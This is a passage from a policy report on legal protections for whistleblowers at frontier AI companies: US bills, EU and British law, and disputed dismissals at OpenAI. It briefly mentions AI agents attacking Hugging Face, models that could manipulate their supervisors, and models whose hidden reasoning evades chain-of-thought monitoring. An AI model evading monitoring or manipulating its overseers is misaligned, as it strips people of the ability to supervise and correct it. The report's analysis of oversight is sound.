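Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. In their analysis, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative published in July 2026, they propose five groups of amendments, covering what people can report, who can report it, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the description of what people can report. They say no other federal whistleblower law contains these words. Suppose the company with the pathogen result adds a filter that blocks a few keywords, then claims to have responded appropriately. They argue that a tester would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This seems to overstate her burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief that the filter was inadequate. But the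 wording also creates a timing problem. If she went straight to an official after finding the danger, the company might not yet have failed to respond.

They would also let people report breaches of state AI laws. As the bill stands, an employee who reported that her company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework would have to rely on California law unless the company had also broken a federal law.

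The bill doesn't clearly protect outside evaluators who report wrongdoing. If a researcher at an organisation like METR discovered that an AI company had hidden bad test results from a regulator, the bill might not stop the company from retaliating against her, because she isn't its employee. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

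The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that this matters in practice. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

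The bill contains no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company earning $5 billion. They would also let courts imprison managers who knowingly retaliate, for up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. They expect few prosecutions and hope the threat would be enough to deter managers. Fines of that size would probably deter retaliation on their own, and the threat of prison might turn companies against a bill that few of them have publicly opposed.

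Their main concern about remedies is whether lost pay would include equity. They cite self-reported figures showing median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If such an engineer lost a year's pay, doubling the whole amount would give her about $1.1 million, while doubling only the cash would give her between $480,000 and $620,000. The bill doesn't make clear whether equity counts, and courts have disagreed about similar questions.

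Gitau and colleagues make four other proposals on remedies. One is a ban on contracts that discourage reports, modelled on Rule 21F-17, because a clause that no court would enforce can still frighten people. Another would let courts protect an employee's job while her case continues. The need for this may be smaller than it looks, since the aviation procedure already allows the Secretary of Labor to order provisional reinstatement.

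Another amendment would protect foreign employees whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer. Dismissal could force them to leave, and double back pay would be poor compensation for that.

Finally, they would treat any punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the company showed otherwise. The safety executive whom Sayidali and colleagues describe objected to a product launch, and OpenAI dismissed her within weeks. If this rule had been in force and her objection had counted as a protected report, OpenAI would have had to show that it dismissed her for another reason.

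The amendment on reporting channels would go furthest. It would protect people who tell the public after a report has not led to adequate action within a reasonable time. It would also protect people who tell the public because they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. It would exclude classified information.

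Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees go directly to the public, which is true for most private employees but not for federal ones. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld protection for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. The AI bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protected him, but it does not protect employees who tell a reporter.

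### Why the bill has not passed

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to the Senate's record. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he couldn't schedule a vote on the bill himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, urged the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, to back the bill. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the bill's latest action in June 2026, more than a year after it happened.

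In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the committee and the usual debate. Any one senator can block this by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so presumably a senator objected, but The Legal 500's account includes no name or reason.

The failure is weak evidence of opposition to the bill itself. According to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026), senators from both parties blocked several unrelated bills in the last week before the election campaign, including one to protect children online. A senator might object to a bill because he dislikes it, because no committee has examined it, or because he wants something in return.

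Grassley and Senator Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That route was more promising because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but other lawmakers want to use it too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a push to attach several bills on chip exports to it.

### Whistleblowers in the wider AI bills

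In 2026, Congress gave more attention to broader proposals for regulating frontier AI. Public accounts of two of them, the Great American AI Act and a draft by Anthropic, mention whistleblower protections but give almost no detail.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents. The draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

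The same two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the original version would have barred states from requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would leave more protective state laws in place. Obernolte had not endorsed it by early December. Descriptions of both versions focus on audits and incident reports and do not mention whistleblower protections.

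Anthropic's draft bill would "protect whistleblowers", according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The draft is private, so outsiders can't check whether its protections resemble SB 53's or the broader ones in Grassley's bill. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a newer outline for legislation. Common Dreams' list of its measures includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, but no protection for employees.

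The two strictest proposals appeared at about the same time. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act and mentions no whistleblower clause in any of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't mention one either. Summaries can omit such clauses, but if the bills contain any, their sponsors haven't emphasized them.

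The SAFE AI Act could still make warnings more likely. Evaluators who worked for the government would be federal employees, and most federal employees already have whistleblower protection. They could report a danger that an AI company's own staff were afraid to mention. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI progress.

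These bills would also create new federal duties, which could extend whistleblower protection even if the bills never mention it. If Congress required companies to follow their safety frameworks, for example, the engineer with the pathogen result could report a breach and be protected under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.

### What preemption could take away

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It could weaken protection for whistleblowers without mentioning them.

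If Congress blocked SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, section 1102.5 would still apply, but employees would have fewer breaches to report. A federal rule of equal strength would make up for this loss, but not a weaker rule or a temporary block with no replacement.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter would be more vulnerable to a federal ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development than California's general whistleblower law, because the chapter applies only to developers of frontier models. A company could argue that the ban covers the chapter too. The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois apply to every industry, so they would be much harder to challenge this way.

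That danger had lessened by December. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. A sentence preserving state whistleblower protections would still be worth adding to any of the bills, since a company that has dismissed someone will look for every argument it can use.

The federal government can also discourage state protections without passing a law. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue and set rules on safety plans and incident reports. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate.

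### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and goes back to a committee. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would lose little progress, because it has hardly advanced since its introduction.

The bill's prospects may improve. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they will control the committees. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. That seems achievable because Republicans helped write the bill. President Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

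The greater risk may be that Congress neglects the bill. The new majority has promised investigations of Nvidia, AI companies and the administration, and several large AI bills will compete for the remaining time. Congress could easily postpone a ten-page bill with support from both parties in the hope that a larger one will include its protections, which would then be lost if the larger bill failed.

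### How the federal proposals do on the four tests

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fail all four tests drawn from the "Right to Warn" letter. It wouldn't stop a company from using a contract or vested equity to prevent public criticism. It wouldn't require an anonymous reporting process, so it offers less than SB 53 on that point. It also wouldn't protect people who discussed a risk in public without revealing secrets, or those who published confidential evidence as a last resort.

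The amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would let the bill pass the last-resort test, at least for information that isn't classified, but it would still fail the other three tests. Their proposed ban on restrictive contracts covers only the disclosures that the bill protects, so a company could still forbid ordinary criticism.

Existing federal law fails every test too. The wider bills can't be scored properly until the exact wording of any whistleblower clauses is public.

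These failures reflect a choice to direct warnings to the government. Grassley's bill would make it much safer for almost anyone at an AI company to report a danger to federal officials, who would then decide what to do and whether to inform the public.

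## European and British law

Unlike the American laws and bills, European Union and British law both protect some people who warn the public. The EU's protection depends on a breach of law, which since August 2026 has included breaches of the AI Act. British law also covers dangers to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. Neither protects most of the people who build frontier models, because they work in California.

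### How the EU directive works

The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019), sets minimum standards that each member state has to write into its own law. It lets people report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, public health and network security. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so exploiting a loophole can count as one. People can also report a breach that is very likely to happen.

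The directive covers far more people than California's SB 53. It protects employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, trainees and anyone who works under a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of someone else's report. Californian law leaves out the freelance contractor who found the pathogen result, but the directive would cover her if EU law governed her contract.

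A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback if they can justify it. Giving feedback means telling the whistleblower what the company or authority has done or plans to do, and why, even if the problem hasn't been fixed.

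The directive's rules on proof are easier for whistleblowers to meet than California's. Suppose a company dismisses a tester a year after her report and says she had been missing deadlines. In California she must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, which could be hard after a year. Under the directive she only has to show that she made the report and lost her job. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing her.

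Whistleblowers who follow the directive also aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think that doing so was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights. But the directive doesn't excuse someone who commits a separate crime to get the evidence, such as hacking into a colleague's account, and it doesn't change the rules on classified information.

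### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The single sentence of Article 87 applies the directive to reports of infringements of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the EU left the article unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. In a 2025 guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch of AIWI give 2 August 2026 as the date from which the directive explicitly covers such reports.

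The requirement that a whistleblower report a breach of law, which resembles the weakness the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about, matters less in Europe because the AI Act imposes more legal duties. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. An employee could therefore report that a model had inadequate cybersecurity, an example given by Koivula and Koch.

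Selling the pathogen model in Europe without serious safeguards would probably be a breach too. Because the breach would be very likely, both the tester and the engineer outside safety work could report the planned release in advance. In California, the engineer might have to wait until the model was public.

Protection is weakest for reports about internal deployment. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reported a risk arising only from internal use. An employee worried about a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain uses only internally, might therefore find no breach of the AI Act to report. Other EU laws might apply if the system broke into a network, but a warning at that point would be late.

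### When EU law protects people who go public

Article 15 of the directive protects people who go public after they have reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action in time. They need not have reported to the company first. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff and Koivula and Koch's guide both describe this condition as if an ignored report to the company could be enough. Under the directive it is not, though a member state can choose to be more generous.

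A tester who went straight to an authority might have to wait a little over three months for an answer, or six if the authority had a good reason for delay. If she waited for her company's answer first, the process could take more than nine months. All of these waits are longer than the two months available after the leaked memo in *AI 2027*.

People can skip the wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. The release of a model that helps make a contagious pathogen seems to fit, since the company can't recall copies of the instructions. Odd test results like those about Agent-4 would be much harder to fit under this exception, and the employee would have to guess how a court would later rule.

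A whistleblower can also go public at once if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is itself involved in the breach. This option might help if a government had become a partner in a secret AGI project, as Kokotajlo fears, unless the government had classified the evidence.

These conditions are close to the letter's fourth demand, for protection when people go public as a last resort. The directive is better in some ways, because it sets deadlines and protects people from lawsuits as well as dismissal. But it covers only reports of breaches of law, while the signatories wanted protection for reporting any AI risk.

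American reformers disagree about copying this model. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect similar public disclosures. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, another AIWI guide from the same month, accept that protecting them is international best practice. They don't recommend it for the United States, however, because it would be unprecedented there. The lack of precedent is a reason to expect opposition, but a weak argument against the idea.

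### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own channel for whistleblowers. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a company the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

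According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members at the office receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within three months, or six at most. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral, but it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice.

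The tool's biggest advantage may be that it gives employees an obvious place to report concerns. One insider at a frontier AI company told AIWI that it would be extremely valuable to have a channel where sharing information was clearly "authorized and appropriate". The office also has more power than most recipients of a warning, since it can demand documents from a company, test a model itself and ask for access to source code.

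However, the office also accepts reports that the law doesn't cover. It invites reports of breaches of the AI Act and of other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may get a careful reading and useful feedback, but she can't count on the directive to protect her if her employer finds out.

For about the first eight months, even people who reported breaches of the Act had no certain protection from retaliation. AIWI argued that the directive already covered the Act because it was a product safety law, but relying on that argument would have been risky for an employee. According to METR, the office could not enforce the rules for frontier models until 2 August 2026. It's therefore too early to judge the tool by its results.

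### A California employee who reports to the AI Office

Suppose a tester in San Francisco, with a contract under Californian law, finds that a model already on sale in Europe gives expert-level help with a pathogen, and that her company left this out of its report to the AI Office. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so her company has probably breached it. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use the tool, and the office could investigate.

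If the company identified and dismissed her, EU law wouldn't protect her. According to Koivula and Koch, workers are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship, regardless of their citizenship. A colleague in Dublin who sent the office the same evidence would be covered, because the directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities.

Californian law might not help her either. SB 53 lists the officials who can receive a protected report, and the AI Office isn't among them. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of American federal, state or local rules, which don't include the AI Act. If the company had also broken SB 53, she could argue that the AI Office was a "government agency" under section 1102.5, but a court would have to agree. The company might also sue her over trade secrets, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for disclosures to American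 officials.

The tester would have some weaker protection. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to a healthy risk culture, which METR says includes, for example, not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. They also promised to tell workers about their whistleblower policies every year. The AI Office could object if a company broke these commitments, but that wouldn't get the tester her job back. AIWI adds that she might qualify for SEC protection, through a separate procedure, if the company had misled its shareholders.

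Her safest course would probably be to see a lawyer and report to California's attorney general, one of the recipients listed in SB 53. If she also wrote to the AI Office, her main protection would be anonymity, which would do little to protect her if only a few people had seen the result.

### Differences between EU countries

Even for a worker with an EU contract, protection depends on how her country has written the directive into law. Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) reports that all 27 member states had passed whistleblower laws by April 2026, but that none could yet be considered fully compliant. The Commission had taken countries to court for passing their laws late, but not for flaws in what those laws say.

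Some national laws implementing the EU directive have serious defects. According to Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*, some countries refuse protection to people who don't report internally first, although the directive lets them go straight to an authority. The same report found gaps in the rules on proof, temporary court orders and compensation. An employee who follows the directive could therefore still lose her case under national law.

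The Commission is now evaluating the directive. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, notes in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted find the scope too narrow. It also warns that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may discourage reports. A broader scope could help people with evidence of a danger that breaks no law. But Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, see revision as both a risk and an opportunity, since governments that reopen the text could also weaken it.

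### British law and Google DeepMind

Britain left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, a year before the deadline for adopting the directive. It relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. British law matters for frontier AI mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The 1998 Act protects workers who report lawbreaking and those who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". They must also reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. The Act doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, and the danger can be in another country. A DeepMind researcher who told her manager about the pathogen result would therefore have a good claim to protection even if releasing the model were legal. She wouldn't have to work in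 safety, and the danger could come from a model that Google used only internally.

The word "likely" could cause trouble for people worried about loss of control. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted the same word, in the part of the Act about breaches of legal obligations, to mean more probable than not. Suppose a Google researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Google could argue that harm isn't likely. She could reply that people exposed to a 10% chance of death are already in danger, even if they will probably survive. I think she has the better argument, but she might not want to risk her career on it.

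Which authority an employee in Britain should tell is less clear. The Act gives special status to regulators on a government list, each for its own subject, but Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive deals with some dangers to the public from work activities, but it has little reason to know how to assess an AI model. Members of Parliament are also on the list. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but isn't a regulator, so a report to it would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to the press, as would a report to the AI Office in Brussels.

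Those stricter conditions resemble the letter's fourth demand more closely than EU law does:

| | The letter's fourth demand | EU directive | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can reveal | Confidential information about AI risks | Breaches of EU law in covered areas | Danger to health or safety, lawbreaking and some other wrongs |
| Where they normally go first | An adequate anonymous process, if there is one | A public authority | The employer or a listed regulator |
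| When they can go public at once | No adequate process exists | Imminent or manifest danger, or an authority is unsafe or unlikely to act | Fear of retaliation, likely concealment of evidence where no listed regulator exists, or an exceptionally serious problem |
| Main limit | Reveal no more than necessary | Reasonable grounds to think the disclosure necessary | Reasonable in all the circumstances, and not for personal gain |

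British law sets no waiting period after which a worker can safely go to a newspaper. A tribunal decides afterwards whether she acted reasonably, considering whom she told and how serious the problem was. She would be in a much stronger position if she gave a specialist journalist a short account of the pathogen result, without the dangerous details, than if she posted the full test online.

A worker who loses her job can claim uncapped compensation, which matters when much of her pay is in equity. She also has seven days after her dismissal to ask a tribunal for a temporary order. But a dismissal counts as retaliation only if her report was the main reason for it, so she would lose if the report had only contributed. The Act covers many contractors and agency workers, but generally not the genuinely self-employed.

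In 2022 Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill to repeal the 1998 Act and set up an independent Office of the Whistleblower. The bill didn't become law. Such an office could have given DeepMind staff somewhere to take a warning that falls outside every regulator's remit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the matters that workers can report, which makes no difference to warnings about AI.

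### The four tests in Europe and Britain

- **Criticism:** Both fail. A company can't use a contract to block a protected report, but it may still be able to use one against ordinary criticism.
- **Anonymous reporting:** Both fail. The directive requires confidential channels but lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. The AI Office does accept them, but no rule guarantees a route to the board or to an independent expert organisation. Britain doesn't require most companies to have a reporting process at all.
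- **Open discussion:** Both fail. A researcher who publicly criticises her company's safety case, using only public documents, gets protection only if she meets the conditions for going public.
- **Last resort:** The EU narrowly fails because it covers only breaches of law, although the AI Act makes many dangerous releases a breach. British law passes for risks to health or safety, if a tribunal agrees that going public was reasonable.

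A DeepMind researcher in London has some legal protection if she gives a newspaper evidence of a lawful but deadly risk after her managers have ignored it, whereas a researcher who did the same at OpenAI's San Francisco office would have almost none.

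## Employees who spoke out, and what happened to them

Most employees who have publicly warned about frontier AI companies since 2024 have given opinions but revealed few new facts. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all of them kept their jobs or left by choice. OpenAI dismissed six people in the best-known disputes, and in five of those cases the alleged offence was leaking or mishandling information.

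An employee who speaks out can reveal a new fact, such as a failed safety test, or give an expert opinion, such as an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A new fact is something outsiders didn't know and could in principle check, so it can start an investigation even if nobody trusts the person who supplied it. An opinion is only as reliable as the expert's judgement, but it is safer to publish because it needn't reveal anything a confidentiality agreement covers.

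### Resignations at OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left the company in May 2024, a month after Daniel Kokotajlo. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That was an opinion, but he also complained that his team had been short of computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had kept that promise.

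Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases for safety reasons. In the replies Axios quotes, neither man says how much computing power the team received.

William Saunders, who had resigned from the same team in February, supported Leike's account when he testified to the Senate that September. He said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). In his opinion, OpenAI was also unlikely to be ready in time for systems that could manipulate their supervisors. A second insider strengthens Leike's account, but former colleagues who quit over the same grievance aren't fully independent witnesses.

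### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the executive dismissed in January 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on superalignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

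Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to dismiss him for taking security concerns to the board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this credible.

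Aschenbrenner says he did share a document with outsiders. He and OpenAI disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired. If his story is true, outsiders learned that an employee had thought OpenAI's security poor enough to warn the board. But they learned it from someone in a dispute with his former employer, after he could no longer do anything about the problem from inside.

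The dismissal of the OpenAI safety executive in January 2026, after she had objected to a product launch, is also disputed. Outsiders learned only that a senior person had opposed the launch. They did not learn of any test result or other evidence that the product was dangerous.

Her objections and OpenAI's accusation of discrimination, which she denies, could both have played a part. A company might have a real complaint against an employee and pursue it harder because she has been inconvenient. People reading the news coverage can't separate those motives, and even a court with all the emails might struggle to.

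### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,100 signatories, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support ways to deliberately control the pace of advanced AI development, because they feared it could move too fast for humans to oversee.

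Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who had coined the term "pacing", later put the number of signatories at 1,386. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies, which would imply a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. After OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, the three wrote in a letter that 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees.

The statement was an expert opinion, and arguing that AI was moving too fast took no inside knowledge. But outsiders hadn't known how many employees thought so. Thirteen people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier, and the four who still worked at OpenAI had signed anonymously. Some of the increase must be due to the companies' growth and to how frightening the summer of 2026 had been. The statement probably also attracted more signatures because it asked the government to act and didn't accuse any one employer.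 The 90% or so who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to or never got round to it.

Signing with hundreds of colleagues is also much safer than speaking alone, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss 394 people at once. It could still dismiss a prominent signatory and give another reason. Wang lost her job about two months later, but the timing alone doesn't show that signing was a factor.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

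Coxon left Anthropic in September because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He had been shaken partly by METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack, which concerned another company. He called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times. He resigned days after reading it. His warning was therefore an expert's interpretation of public evidence, and he revealed no hidden incident at Anthropic.

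His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly without resigning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His statement about the plan was more informative than the percentage, because he was in a good position to know whether one existed and the admission went against his employer's interest.

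Coxon's resignation got the attention of lawmakers and other people outside AI, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The same month, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a pause on developing advanced AI, Common Dreams reported. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also endorsed the idea of pacing after Coxon left. It's hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, because the summer's break-ins may also have influenced them. Still, his resignation, which revealed no secrets, seems to have got at least as much political attention as the break-ins.

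### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni tested models for misalignment and also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

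Their main concern was the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many AI models produce while working on a problem. Researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI staff used it to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. But companies could build models that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. Such models might be more capable, but they would be harder to supervise.

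Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models like that. The *Journal* reported that he posted a link to one such proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The proposal came from Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote their own version. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

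METR then hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face records. Korbak, who was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, messaged him on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, *The Information* published an article claiming that a new technique had made OpenAI's latest model, Astra, more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the article "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff questioned the three researchers and some other employees. The security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, asked to see the researchers' messages with him, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later, in separate meetings that all began at 2 p.m. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*.

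### What the researchers say OpenAI told them

All three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong:

- Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying which messages it meant. He later described the charge as using "unsanctioned channels" to talk to a third party.
- Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.
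- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and says she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the groups responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source for the article in *The Information* and said it had damaged their work. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never asked them about it.

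They then made three modest recommendations: OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let staff keep talking openly to outside researchers. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess".

The letter contained few new facts about danger. It said that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, but Pachocki had already publicly called this a problem. The new information was about OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff, and most of it is in dispute.

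### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company again accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes.

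OpenAI has never publicly said what the breach was. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's inbox was not in itself a problem.

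OpenAI's vagueness is poor evidence of whether its case is strong or weak. The company may have good reasons to withhold details, which could expose other employees or trade secrets, or weaken its position if the researchers sued. But anyone with a weak case would also prefer to be vague. The spokeswoman's remark about Wang leaves OpenAI's objection unclear. If the access wasn't the problem, OpenAI must have had some other complaint about what Wang did with it.

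Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three employees after an investigation, that the three had pushed for safety measures inside the company, and that some of them used Signal. The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company and why OpenAI dismissed the employees.

### What followed by December

On the day of the first report, before either side had given a detailed account, Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss employees for sharing safety information.

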